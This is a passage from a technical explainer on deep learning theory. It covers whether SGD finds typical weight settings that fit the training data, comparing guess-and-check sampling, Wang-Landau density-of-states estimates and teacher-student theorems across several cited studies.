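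Changing the settings of a single optimiser had effects of similar size. Adam's error rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 to 2.67% with batches of 512, but was 2.14% when the larger batches were combined with steps four times as large. With the squared loss, larger batches improved accuracy. Training for another 64 passes after the network first fit all the training data reduced Adam's error from 2.20% to about 1.7%, and with cross-entropy loss it generally brought the optimiser distribution closer to the posterior. Mingard and colleagues suggest that networks stopped as soon as they fit the data may not have had time to reach functions in proportion to their long-run probabilities.

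## Drawing random weights until the network fits the data

Mingard and colleagues used formulas for infinitely wide networks because random weights almost never fit 10,000 labels. With only a handful of training examples, researchers can sample the posterior directly. They draw all the weights at random, keep the network if it labels every training example correctly, and repeat until they have enough networks. They call this guess and check.

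The networks that survive are exact draws from the posterior P_B(f|S), whatever the width of the network.

Guess and check needs many draws, on average 1/P(S) for each network kept. If a random network labelled each of n images from two classes by a fair coin flip, P(S) would be 2^−n. Sixteen images would take about 65,500 draws, 32 images about 4.3 billion, and 64 images about 1.8 × 10^19. With ten classes, P(S) would be 10^−n, so even ten images would take ten billion draws. Guess and check is therefore practical only for tiny training sets, usually with two classes.

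### The experiment behind the volume hypothesis

In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) trained the image network VGG13 with 11 gradient methods and two gradient-free methods. All the trained networks generalised far better than a linear model. The paper attributes this largely to the geometry of the loss function, since the choice of optimiser seemed to matter less. But optimisers that improve a network step by step could all share some bias, and guess and check removes that possibility.

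*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) used guess and check for this purpose and named the volume hypothesis. The team included two members of the earlier group. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, in a version with more than 10,000 weights. The network had to tell apart two classes of MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs, given between 2 and 32 training examples. For guess and check, the team drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1.

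Like the digit network of Mingard and colleagues, LeNet can represent very bad solutions. In a talk on the paper, Chiang and colleagues report that it can label all its training images correctly and still misclassify 10,000 test images. The conference slides for *Loss Landscapes are all you need* (2023) give a toy example in which SGD on a deliberately "poisoned" loss fits 11 training examples and fails on five test examples.

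Chiang and colleagues compared the two methods at equal loss. Networks that fit the training set can still differ in loss, because the usual loss keeps falling as the outputs for the correct class grow. For example, multiplying a fitting ReLU network's weights by ten lowers its loss without changing its predicted labels. To remove this effect, the researchers rescaled each layer's weights to a standard size before computing the loss. They then grouped networks with similar normalised loss and compared test accuracy within each group.

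Within each band of normalised loss, guess and check performed similarly to SGD and much better than linear models. Networks with lower normalised loss did better on the test images, even though all had perfect training accuracy. Chiang and colleagues concluded that volume alone lets networks generalise when data are scarce, which would make the bias of SGD a secondary effect.

This conclusion depends heavily on the bands. In the same talk, the researchers say that SGD would do "much much better" without them, because most networks from guess and check have a high normalised loss. Suppose that low-loss networks score 96% and high-loss networks 82%, whichever method produced them. If 95% of SGD's networks have low loss but only 5% of those from guess and check do, the averages are 95.3% and 82.7%. The two methods would then match within each band but differ by more than 12 points overall.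 The overall averages are the right test of whether SGD returns a typical fitting network, because a tendency to reach low normalised loss may be the very thing SGD adds.

To fit more examples and more classes, Chiang and colleagues used other methods without gradients, including pattern search, which changes one weight at a time, and a random search around the best network found so far. Test accuracy was again similar to SGD's. But they acknowledge that these runs don't directly support the volume hypothesis. A search that moves gradually towards a fit doesn't sample the fitting weights evenly and may have a bias of its own.

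### The size of the starting weights

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that the result depended on where SGD started. For their main test, they trained on eight zeros and eight sevens from MNIST. They produced 2,000 LeNets that fit these images with guess and check and another 2,000 with SGD, using batches of two images and 60 passes through the data. The test set contained 2,008 images.

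With weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on the test images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. Kaiming initialisation, the standard choice for ReLU networks, gives smaller weights to layers with more inputs, so that signals keep roughly the same size from layer to layer. With it, SGD's average rose to 96.3%, while the average for guess and check stayed about the same.

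Smaller weights make no difference to guess and check in a ReLU network without added constants, because multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number multiplies both outputs by that number and leaves the labels unchanged. The LeNets in the experiment do have added constants, but the accuracy of guess and check was similar under all four weight distributions that Peleg and Hein tried.

SGD is sensitive to the size of the outputs. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss on one training example is

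loss = log(1 + e^(−z)),

where z is the output for the correct class minus the output for the wrong one. The network labels the example correctly when z is positive. As z increases, the loss falls at a rate of 1 / (1 + e^z), which is 0.27 at z = 1 but only 0.000045 at z = 10. LeNet has five layers, so without added constants, making every weight five times as large multiplies z by 5^5, or 3,125. An example with z = 1 in the smaller network has z = 3,125 in the larger one, where the gradient is zero for all practical purposes.

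With large starting weights, SGD therefore nearly stops once the network classifies every training image correctly, even if some of the images lie very close to the decision boundary. Peleg and Hein confirmed this by tracking the size of the gradients during training. With smaller starting weights, SGD continues to move the boundary away from the training images after it has fitted them.

They also tried a uniform distribution between −0.2 and 0.2, which is the original distribution with every weight divided by five. Apart from the effect of the added constants, both ranges give the same function prior and posterior. SGD still did considerably better from the smaller range, so the optimiser distribution cannot match the posterior in both cases. This comparison separates the effect of SGD's starting point from that of the function prior, which the earlier tanh experiments could not do.

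These results suggest that the architecture plays a large role. Sampling uniformly over functions would give 50% accuracy, while guess and check reaches 82.8% without any optimiser. Typical networks that fit the data therefore achieve about 33 of the 46 points by which well-initialised SGD beats chance. But SGD makes less than a quarter as many errors as guess and check, so the volume hypothesis holds here only if "generalising well" means doing much better than chance, rather than doing as well as SGD.

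All the networks in this test fitted the same 16 images, so the exact percentages may depend on those images. But Peleg and Hein found the same pattern with 4 and with 32 examples, with threes against fives, and with two pairs of CIFAR-10 classes.

Part of SGD's advantage comes from training beyond the first fit, whereas Mingard and colleagues usually stopped at that point. But after only eight steps, a single pass through the data, SGD's networks were already more accurate than those from guess and check, both on average and at equal loss. The two groups had similar normalised losses at that stage.

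### Two ways to normalise the loss

Peleg and Hein also disagree with Chiang and colleagues about how to compare losses across networks of different widths. The original method divides the difference between the two outputs by the size of every layer:

γ(x) = g(x) / (‖W_1‖_F × ... × ‖W_L‖_F).

Here g(x) is the difference between the outputs for image x, L is the number of layers, and ‖W_l‖_F is the Frobenius norm of layer l, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The result replaces g(x) in the loss.

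Peleg and Hein divide by steepness instead:

ρ(x) = g(x) / max ‖∇g‖,

where max ‖∇g‖ is the fastest rate at which g can change as the image changes. This has a geometric meaning. On the decision boundary g is zero, and it cannot grow faster than the maximum rate, so the image must be at least |ρ(x)| away from the boundary. The true maximum is hard to compute, so they use the steepest slope at any training or test image. This may be too low, in which case ρ(x) no longer guarantees a minimum distance.

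The product of Frobenius norms also limits the steepness, but only loosely, and the gap tends to grow with width. A layer that passes on k signals unchanged, for example, never magnifies a change in its input, so its steepness is 1. Its Frobenius norm, however, is √k, which is 2 for four units and 10 for 100. So two networks with the same margins can have different normalised losses because one is wider.

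The choice of normalisation reverses one of Chiang and colleagues' results. They had reported that wider networks from guess and check were more accurate within a given loss band, and took this as a sign that good solutions gain volume as networks grow. Peleg and Hein reproduced the improvement with the original normalisation, but when they used their own, accuracy within a band fell as the networks got wider. Some bands also contained no networks from one of the two methods, so the methods could not be compared there.

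Average test accuracy avoids the problem because it requires no normalisation. For guess and check, it estimates the expected accuracy of a random network that fits the training set. Peleg and Hein accept the original normalisation for networks of the same architecture, so this dispute mainly affects the claims about width. The near tie between SGD and guess and check came from the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to either criticism.

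### Wider and deeper networks

To study width, Peleg and Hein shrank every layer of LeNet in several steps, from 43,746 weights down to 269 for the digit tasks. Even the smallest version could fit any labelling of the training sets they used. They also tested a fully connected network and a small residual network. For each size of training set, they used each method to generate 100 networks that fit the data, and repeated this with four different sets of training images.

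In every case, networks trained with SGD generalised better as they got wider. Networks found by guess and check generalised about equally well at every width, apart from a slight improvement among the narrowest LeNets on CIFAR-10. The chance that a random network fits the training data also hardly changed with width. A network with over 160 times as many weights was therefore no more likely to fit the data by accident and generalise badly, but it generalised better than a small one only when it was trained with SGD.

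Similarly, as LeNet became wider, SGD found networks whose decision boundaries lay much further from the training images, while the margins of randomly drawn networks that fit the data grew only slightly. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser's bias towards large margins. Their evidence is correlational, since they didn't vary the margins separately.

Good solutions also exist in the narrowest networks. When Peleg and Hein trained the smallest LeNet on 400 examples, it fitted them all and generalised well. The same weights fit any smaller training set drawn from the 400, but SGD doesn't find such weights when it has only a few examples. Peleg and Hein suggest that a different optimiser might make small networks generalise better.

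Peleg and Hein tested the effect of depth by starting from a LeNet with five layers and 4,753 weights and repeatedly removing the largest layer until only two layers and 198 weights remained. Deeper networks found by guess and check always generalised worse, and random draws of their weights were less likely to fit the training data. Networks trained with SGD generalised about as well or worse as depth increased. Margins shrank with depth for both methods. Because the trends were similar, Peleg and Hein attribute the harm from depth to architectural bias.

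This attribution is less clear for the easiest task, telling zeros from sevens. There, SGD kept its accuracy as LeNet got deeper while guess and check became less accurate, so SGD's advantage grew. On harder pairs of classes, both became less accurate. Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well with enough data, and they suspect the same is true of random networks that fit the data. The width result may not be general either. Pakman and colleagues, who estimated volumes for networks with weights of −1 and +1, found that wider random networks generalised better, while depth had mixed effects.

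### Starting SGD from a network that already fits

If SGD sampled evenly from the weights that fit the training data, running it on networks already sampled that way should leave their average test accuracy unchanged. Peleg and Hein tested this with 500 LeNets found by guess and check, all of which already fit the 16 training images of zeros and sevens. Their average test accuracy was 82.5%. Further training with SGD on the same images raised the average to 95% and improved almost every network.

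All 500 networks classified the training data correctly from the start, so training accuracy could no longer distinguish them. SGD moved from typical networks that fit the data to less typical ones that generalise better. The final networks had about the same accuracy and normalised loss as those SGD reached from ordinary random weights, so starting with weights that already fit the data gave no advantage.

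The result depends on the cross-entropy loss, which keeps changing the weights after all the labels are right. The perceptron rule in the earlier example changes nothing once a unit fits, so it would have left all 500 networks unchanged. Any claim about whether SGD samples uniformly therefore has to include the loss and the point at which training stops.

### Larger training sets

Peleg and Hein used guess and check to find networks that fit 128 images of zeros and sevens. If random networks chose each label as if by a coin toss, each fit would have taken about 3.4 × 10^38 draws, which no computer could make. Random networks must therefore match these labels far more often than coin tosses would.

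The reason is that the cost of each additional example depends on how well random fitting networks generalise. If S_n is a training set with n examples and S_(n+1) is the same set with one more, then

P(S_(n+1)) = P(S_n) × (chance that a random network fitting S_n gets the new example right).

The last factor, averaged over possible new examples, is the test accuracy of guess and check. At an accuracy of 82.8%, each additional example multiplies the number of draws by about 1.2, compared with 2 for coin tosses. Going from 16 to 128 examples at that rate would multiply the draws by over a billion, compared with about 5 × 10^33 for coin tosses. The increase would be smaller if accuracy improved as examples were added, and larger if some images were especially hard.

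With 128 examples, Peleg and Hein found the same trends as with 32. Greater width improved SGD but not guess and check, while greater depth made guess and check worse and left SGD about the same. They tested this larger training set only on a pair of digits that are easy to tell apart. For harder classes, or for all ten digits at once, guess and check soon needs too many draws to be practical.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves limits on the error of randomly chosen networks that fit the data when a smaller network can explain that data. Pakman and colleagues estimated volumes for training sets of up to 600 images in ten classes, and found that the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. The 13.5-point gap with 16 images is therefore a poor guide to training on thousands of images, where Mingard and colleagues found almost equal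 error rates for SGD and their approximate posterior.

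## Estimating how many weight settings generalise well

Guess and check fails on larger training sets because random networks almost never fit them. Physicists face a similar problem when they estimate how many arrangements of a material's atoms have a very unusual energy. They have developed methods that don't depend on finding such arrangements by chance, and two research groups have applied these methods to neural networks. One group found that typical networks that fit the training data often generalise better than networks trained with SGD, while the other found that they generalise clearly worse.

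Both groups estimate the density of states, g(A, Q). This is the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q, or their volume if the weights are continuous. The threshold unit with 27 settings is small enough that we can list every value of g. Let the training examples again be (0,0) and (1,0), and let the correct function be the constant 0.

| | Neither unseen input right | One right | Both right |
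|---|---|---|---|
| Both training examples right | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| One right | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Neither right | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The top row contains the 15 settings that fit, and 12 of them also get both unseen inputs right. In general, the share of fitting weights with test accuracy Q is

g(A_max, Q) / Σ_Q' g(A_max, Q'),

where A_max is perfect training accuracy. This is the distribution of test accuracy that sampling uniformly over weights would produce.

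The density of states does not record which function a network computes. Two networks with 90% test accuracy belong to the same cell of the table even if they misclassify completely different images. If the test accuracy of trained networks is far from that of typical fitting networks, SGD can't be sampling uniformly over weights, but similar accuracies would not show that it is. The method is better suited to testing the volume hypothesis, which concerns only how well the fitting networks generalise.

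### The Wang-Landau algorithm

The smallest network that Pakman and colleagues studied has 75,958 weights, each −1 or +1. The number of possible settings has 22,866 digits, so no computer could count them one by one. Pakman and colleagues instead used an algorithm that the physicists Wang and Landau published in 2001. It moves through the weight settings by small random changes and is designed to spend the same amount of time in every cell of the table, however few settings the cell contains.

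If g were already known, this would be easy. The walker would accept each proposed change with probability

min(1, g(old) / g(new)),

where g(old) and g(new) are the values for the current cell and the proposed one. In the threshold example, the walker would always accept a move from the top right cell, with 12 settings, to the top left cell, with one. It would accept the reverse move only one time in 12. Since the top right cell also has 12 times as many settings, the two effects cancel and the walker spends equal time in both cells.

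In practice g is unknown, so the algorithm estimates it during the walk:

1. Set the estimate of g to 1 in every cell, all visit counts to zero, and a factor f to e, about 2.718.
2. Propose a small change, such as flipping the signs of a few weights, and compute the new training and test accuracy.
3. Accept the change with the probability above, using the current estimates, and otherwise keep the old weights.
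4. Multiply the estimate for the current cell by f and add one to its visit count.
5. Once the visits are nearly even (for example, when the least visited cell has at least 80% of the average), reset the counts, replace f with its square root, and continue from step 2. Stop when f is very close to 1.

The fourth step pushes the walker out of crowded cells, because each visit to a cell raises its estimate, which makes the walker more likely to leave and less likely to return. The estimates stop changing relative to one another only when the walker visits all cells equally often, which happens only when the estimates are proportional to the true values. The large early values of f produce rough estimates quickly, and the smaller later values refine them.

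Dai and Liu (2019) showed in *The Wang-Landau Algorithm as Stochastic Optimization and Its Acceleration* that the algorithm is a form of stochastic gradient descent. It minimises a convex function of the logarithms of the estimates, so the search can't get stuck in a false minimum. They used this to establish how fast it converges.

Guess and check samples each cell in proportion to its size. If random networks labelled 300 images from ten classes by chance, only one in 10^300 would label them all correctly. The Wang-Landau walker can move from a network that gets 299 images right to one that gets all 300 right by changing a few weights, so it only has to compare the sizes of neighbouring cells. If each additional correct label made the number of settings ten times smaller, 300 such comparisons would together measure a factor of 10^300.

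The disadvantage is that successive networks are closely related, while guess and check draws each one independently. A walker could miss a group of good networks that small changes rarely reach. Pakman and colleagues reduced this risk with replica exchange, in which several walkers cover overlapping ranges of accuracy and sometimes swap networks.

### Treating weights as moving particles

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, adapted the method to continuous weights. They treated each weight as the position of a particle and the training loss as the energy of the system, and simulated its motion with molecular dynamics, the standard technique for simulating atoms. The entropy, S, is the logarithm of the volume of weight space with a given training loss and test accuracy, so a high-entropy state is a combination of loss and accuracy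 that many weight settings share.

A later study by the same group, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, gives the equation of motion for each weight c_i as

d²c_i/dt² = −∂S/∂c_i,

where S is the current estimate of the entropy. The force pushes the network towards combinations with lower estimated entropy. As in the original algorithm, each visit raises the estimate at the current point, so the network gradually moves on to combinations it has visited less.

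To compute the force, the simulation multiplies the slope of S with respect to the loss by the gradient of the loss, then adds a similar term for a smooth approximation of test accuracy, since test accuracy itself changes in jumps. The simulation uses the same kind of gradient as ordinary training, but it can move the network to higher loss as well as lower. Friction and random kicks keep the average speed constant. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of weights, which allowed Yang and colleagues to study networks with up to about a million of them.

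The researchers limited the weights to a fixed range to keep the volume finite, so "typical" in these studies means typical of weights drawn uniformly from that range.

Yang and colleagues tested four tasks, including MNIST and a regression on points arranged in a spiral. At low training loss, typical networks often matched or outperformed the ones that SGD found. On MNIST, with 250 training images and a training loss of 0.04, typical networks had a test accuracy of about 76%, compared with 68% for SGD. They call this the high-entropy advantage. The result supports a strong form of the volume hypothesis, in which solutions that generalise well fill most of the low-loss volume and the optimiser's bias harms generalisation.

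However, the advantage faded in networks with 1,000 units per layer, or about a million weights, and the journal version, *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), describes it as more pronounced in narrower networks. If SGD sampled uniformly from the low-loss weights, its networks would generalise as well as typical low-loss networks, so the results for wide networks are more consistent with uniform sampling.

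The comparison also depends on how well SGD was tuned. Pakman and colleagues describe it as highly optimised, but Yang and colleagues tuned only the learning rate (the size of the steps) and the batch size. The best batch size was often at the edge of the range they tried, so one outside that range might have worked better. They did not tune the size of the starting weights. Tuning it raised SGD's accuracy by almost 13 points in Peleg and Hein's experiment, which is more than the eight-point advantage on MNIST. The spiral regression used Adam as its optimiser.

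### Networks that generalise long after they fit

The group found a much larger advantage in networks that show grokking. These networks fit their training data early but do badly on test examples. After much more training, their test accuracy suddenly rises to nearly 100%. Zhang, Shang and colleagues studied grokking in a one-layer transformer that learned arithmetic modulo 67, where only the remainder after division by 67 counts. Given two numbers, x and y, the network had to compute x + y, x² + y or x³ + xy² + y. It trained on half of the 4,489 possible pairs. The network showed grokking on the first two tasks but never generalised on the third.

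For the first two tasks, typical networks with low training loss generalised far better than the networks gradient training had found when it first fitted the data. If training had sampled uniformly from the weights that fit the data, it would have produced networks that generalised as soon as they fitted it. The optimiser's bias therefore harmed generalisation on these tasks, at least until training had gone on for a long time.

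The researchers also found no entropy barrier between memorising and generalising, meaning no low-volume region that networks must pass through before they can generalise. Earlier work had described grokking as a first-order phase transition, like water freezing, which would involve such a barrier. The researchers instead compare grokking to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast for its atoms to settle and then slowly moves towards a more stable arrangement. On this view, gradient training "cools" the network too quickly.

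The entropy landscape describes each network by only two numbers, its training loss and its test accuracy. It can show that there is plenty of volume at every intermediate test accuracy, but not that easy paths connect one level to the next. Grokking can therefore be slow even if the landscape shows no barrier.

When the researchers fixed the overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) at 30, grokking disappeared and the high-entropy advantage became much smaller. The result therefore depends considerably on the choice of region in weight space. The researchers also built an experimental optimiser, WanD, based on the Wang-Landau method. On modular addition, it was about as fast as AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights, and it almost eliminated grokking. WanD often found networks that had large weights and still generalised, so small weights are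 not necessary for generalisation on this task.

These results qualify Peleg and Hein's finding that further SGD training improved LeNets that already fit the training data and moved them away from typical fitting networks. Further training also improves these transformers, but it does so by moving them towards typical fitting networks. The direction of the optimiser's bias evidently depends on the task and on the length of training.

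### Networks with weights of −1 and +1

Pakman and colleagues wanted to find out why Peleg and Hein had found a clear advantage for SGD while Yang and colleagues had found the opposite. They suspected that the size of the training set accounted for the difference, so they measured the density of states for training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes. The images came from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures.

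The base model has one convolutional layer with six filters, followed by a layer of 64 units and then ten outputs. A deeper model adds a second convolutional layer. A wider model has 128 units instead of 64, for a total of 151,862 weights. Every weight is −1 or +1, so the overall size of a model's weights is the same in every setting.

The walkers flipped three to nine weights at a time and tested each proposed change on the full training set and about 10,000 test images. Each walker completed about 1.5 million steps an hour. The run for the base model with 300 MNIST images took 274 hours, and the run for the wider model with 600 images took 645 hours, or nearly 27 days.

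To save time, the researchers covered only networks with at most five training errors and with test accuracy inside a window ten percentage points wide. They centred the window near the peak of the density, which they had found in preliminary runs. This gives the relative number of fitting networks at each test accuracy in the window, but not the share of all weight settings that fit. The density fell so steeply away from the peak that a random fitting network would almost certainly have close to the peak accuracy, so they used that accuracy as the score for random sampling.

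For comparison, they trained the same networks with gradients. Ordinary SGD can't make small changes to weights that are limited to two values, so they used BinaryConnect, which stores a real number for each weight. The network uses the signs of these numbers as its weights, and training adjusts the numbers, so a weight changes only when its number changes sign. They ran both full-batch training, which used all the training images at every step, and mini-batch training, which used a random subset. Both used Adam with a fixed learning rate of 0.0001, so neither was plain SGD.

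The table gives the results for the base model. The last column is the error rate of random sampling divided by that of full-batch training, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Training images | Random sampling | Full-batch training | Mini-batch training | Full-batch advantage (points) | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% | 30.2 | 1.73 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% | 16.6 | 1.99 |
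| MNIST, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% | 13.5 | 2.17 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% | 27.1 | 1.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% | 14.4 | 1.61 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% | 9.1 | 1.39 |

The random noise from small batches does not explain the advantage of gradient training. Full-batch training had higher average accuracy than small-batch training in 16 of 18 cases across all models, datasets and training set sizes. The differences were sometimes small compared with the variation between runs, and using a single learning rate may have favoured one method.

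### Does the optimiser's advantage fade with more data?

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the training set grows. Most of the decline, in percentage points, comes between 30 and 300 images, where the advantage shrank in all 12 comparisons (three models, two datasets and two training methods). From 300 to 600 images, it shrank in five of six comparisons for full-batch training, but for mini-batch training it shrank in three and grew in three.

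Gaps in percentage points tend to shrink as accuracy rises, whatever the optimiser does. Random sampling reached 75% on MNIST with 600 images, so even a perfect method could have beaten it by only 25 points, less than the 30.2-point gap with 30 images. The ratio of random sampling's error rate to the optimiser's doesn't have this ceiling. By this measure, the relative advantage of full-batch training was larger with 600 images than with 30 for all three models on MNIST, and smaller for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

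The ratio also depends on the training method. For the base model on MNIST, it fell from 1.62 to 1.37 with mini-batches but rose with full batches. For the wider model, it rose with both.

Part of the decline on Fashion-MNIST may reflect problems with the training runs. Doubling the training set from 300 to 600 images raised the base model's accuracy under random sampling from 62.1% to 67.3%, but its accuracy under full-batch training barely changed, from 76.5% to 76.4%. The deeper model's accuracy under full-batch training fell from 72.8% to 71.0%. More data normally helps, so the fixed learning rate may have been poorly suited to the larger set. The results at 600 images also varied a lot, by 4.0 points for the base model and 5.2 for the deeper one.

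Gradient training still beat random sampling in every comparison at 600 images. The smallest gap was 5.4 points, for full-batch training of the deeper model on Fashion-MNIST, and the largest was the 13.5 points in the table. The optimiser's bias helped these networks more than doubling the training set did. For all three models on both datasets, either form of gradient training on 300 images beat random sampling on 600.

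The peaks of the density also became sharper as the training sets grew, so the random fitting networks became more alike in accuracy. This complicates the claim that gradient training approaches uniform sampling over weights. Near its peak at Q*, the density roughly follows

log g(Q) ≈ log g(Q*) − c(Q − Q*)²/2,

where a larger c means a sharper peak. A network with a given advantage over the peak is therefore rarer when c is larger. For the base model on MNIST, the gap fell from 30.2 to 13.5 points, which makes its square about five times smaller. If c rose more than fivefold, the trained networks with 600 images would be even rarer among fitting networks than those with 30, despite the smaller gap. This is only a rough guide, because the curve may have a different shape so far from the peak.

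The trend can't be extended with confidence to ordinary training sets. With 10,000 images, Mingard and colleagues found almost equal error rates for SGD and their approximate posterior. That would fit a gap that eventually closes, but their networks had continuous weights and only two classes to tell apart. Madhow and Wang prove that, for continuous weights, a bound on the error of randomly drawn networks that fit the training data falls as the training set grows. SGD's error also falls, however, and their theorem does not compare the two.

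### Whether data size reconciles the studies

Pakman and colleagues argue that the results conflict because the studies used different amounts of data. In their view, Yang and colleagues used many more examples than Peleg and Hein, so SGD's advantage should have shrunk.

The training set sizes do not support this explanation. Yang and colleagues used 40 data points for the spiral and 250 images for MNIST, where typical networks beat SGD by about eight points. Pakman and colleagues used 300 MNIST images and found that random sampling trailed mini-batch training by 6.5 to 14.9 points, depending on the model. If the amount of data were the main cause, SGD should have had a slightly larger advantage at 250 images than at 300, but it had a disadvantage.

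The two studies report different results for both typical and trained networks. In the study by Yang and colleagues, typical networks reached 76% and SGD reached 68%. In the other, typical networks reached between 66.6% and 70.5%, and mini-batch training reached between 77.0% and 83.6%. Fifty extra images are unlikely to explain an improvement of nine points or more in the trained networks. Weak tuning by Yang and colleagues is a plausible cause, though the networks also had different architectures.

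Tuning can't explain why the typical networks differ between the two studies, because no optimiser produced them. Yang and colleagues studied networks with continuous weights within fixed limits, at a chosen training loss, while Pakman and colleagues studied networks with weights of −1 and +1 that labelled every training image correctly. Requiring a loss of 0.04 excludes many networks that label every image correctly but have a higher loss, which may raise the average accuracy of the rest. If so, part of the high-entropy advantage would come from requiring low loss rather than only correct labels.

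## Theorems about randomly chosen networks that fit the data

The density estimates stop at 600 training images because larger runs take too long. Theorems have no such limit, but they need assumptions about the correct function. Several papers prove that randomly chosen networks which fit the training data generalise well if a much smaller network can compute the correct function. Another proves that, for one simple kind of network, randomly chosen networks which fit the data can do no better than chance even where gradient descent succeeds.

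### From the number of guesses to the number of examples

The correct function, called the target, has some probability p under the function prior. The target always fits, so guess and check takes at most 1/p draws on average to find a network that fits. The draws don't depend on the training data, so we could list all the candidates before collecting any examples. Guess and check returns the first candidate on the list that fits. Only the first 1/p or so candidates matter, however many functions the network can compute.

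The chance that a candidate with an error rate above ε gets n independent examples all right is at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). If the list has T candidates, the chance that any such candidate fits all n examples is at most T e^(−εn). This bound falls to a chosen limit δ once n reaches ln(T/δ)/ε. Since T is roughly 1/p, the number of examples needed grows like log(1/p).

Buzaglo and colleagues prove a precise version. If p is below 1/2, δ is below 1/5 and

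n > (ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε,

then a random network that fits the n examples has an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability covers both the luck of the training set and the luck of the draw.

Suppose p = 2^−50, or about one in 10^15, and we want an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence. A list of 6 × 10^15 candidates has a 0.5% chance of not containing the target. With 833 examples, the chance that any candidate on the list with an error above 5% fits them all is also below 0.5%, so the total risk is below 1%. The formula gives a slightly more cautious number, (34.7 + 15.9) / 0.05, or 1,012 examples.

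This calculation doesn't use the number of weights. Making the target half as likely adds only 14 examples. The classical bound for a finite set of functions instead counts every weight setting, so it requires about 28 million examples for a network with a million weights and four possible values for each.

The same reasoning limits the volume of bad solutions for a given training set. With p = 2^−50 and 2,000 examples, for at least 99.996% of training sets, networks with an error of 5% or more make up less than 0.004% of the weights that fit the data. This is a proven form of the volume hypothesis, provided p is large enough.

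Sampling uniformly over functions never meets this condition if the network can compute every labelling. With N possible inputs and two labels, p is 2^−N and ln(1/p) is about 0.69N. For an error of 5%, the formula requires almost 14 times as many examples as there are possible inputs.

### Why a large network often computes a small network's function

Buzaglo and colleagues use a simple code to explain how p can be large. Suppose each setting is a string of 1,000 bits, but the machine that reads it ignores everything after the first end marker. If a function has a 20-bit description, including the marker, the other 980 bits can take any value. At least 2^980 of the 2^1000 strings then compute the function, so its probability is at least 2^−20, or about one in a million. A function that needs 900 bits may have a probability of only 2^−900. If the code instead allowed only strings that stop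 at the marker, and no two strings computed the same function, sampling strings uniformly would also sample functions uniformly.

Neural networks have similar slack. Suppose a small network, usually called the teacher, computes the target, and the large network, the student, has the same number of layers. The student computes the same function as the teacher if some of its units have the teacher's weights and every weight from an extra unit to one of these is zero. The extra units then have no effect on the output, so their incoming weights can take any value.

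Suppose each weight can take Q values, including zero, with equal probability. Layer l has d_l units in the student and d*_l in the teacher, and layer 0 is the input. The copy fixes all the weights and added constants that feed the copied units, so

ln(1/p) ≤ ln Q × Σ d*_l (d_(l−1) + 1).

The bound improves if each unit also has a scale, a single number that multiplies its weighted sum. Setting an extra unit's scale and added constant to zero switches it off (if the activation rule turns zero into zero), and then its outgoing weights are free as well. In that case

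ln(1/p) ≤ ln Q × Σ (d*_l d*_(l−1) + 2d_l).

In this example, the student has 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and one output, and the teacher's hidden layers have 20 units. Each weight has four possible values. The last column gives the number of examples that guarantees an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence.

| Weights counted | Number | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| All weights of the plain student | 1,103,001 | 30.6 million |
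| Weights fixed by the copy, plain student | 23,041 | 639,000 |
| Weights fixed by the copy, student with scales | 6,422 | 178,000 |
| All weights of the plain teacher | 2,461 | 68,000 |

Random sampling from the student therefore needs far fewer examples than its size would suggest, though more than sampling from the teacher. Both copy counts still grow with the student's width. The large reduction in examples also depends on sampling. All weight settings are equally probable, so picking the single most probable one that fits the data would not reduce the number of examples needed.

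The theorem requires a teacher that is right on practically every input, and nobody knows how small such a teacher could be for real images. Buzaglo and colleagues instead calculate how small it would have to be for the bound to hold on ImageNet. For ResNet18, an image network with a test error of 30%, the bound would hold if there were a perfect teacher with an eighth as many channels per layer and about 241,000 weights. For ResNet50, with a test error of 25%, the teacher could have only about 159,000 weights. The researchers can't check whether such teachers exist, since ordinary training might not find them.

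Berchenko's *Simplicity bias in overparameterized machine learning* (2024) follows the same logic. As Buzaglo and colleagues describe it, the paper proves generalisation results for randomly sampled trees that learn Boolean functions, and also discusses random deep networks. Pakman and colleagues, who include Berchenko, point out that in both papers the function prior replaces a finite list of candidates, so a function's complexity is measured by its probability rather than by the number of weights. They prefer this account to one based on volume, since what counts as a good solution changes with the target. The theorems are consistent with this view, because they give no useful guarantee for a target with a tiny p, even when the network and the prior stay the same.

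### Training sets with wrong labels

The basic argument fails if some training labels are wrong, because the target no longer fits them all. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to this case for networks with binary inputs, threshold units, weights of 0 or 1, and a scale of −1, 0 or 1 on each unit. A teacher produces the labels, and noise then flips each one with probability η.

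The proof constructs a network that fits even the flipped labels. One part of it copies the teacher, and another outputs 1 on exactly those training examples whose labels were flipped. Two extra layers combine the outputs so that the second part reverses the first. The memorising part needs roughly H(η) × n weights, where

H(η) = −η log2 η − (1 − η) log2(1 − η)

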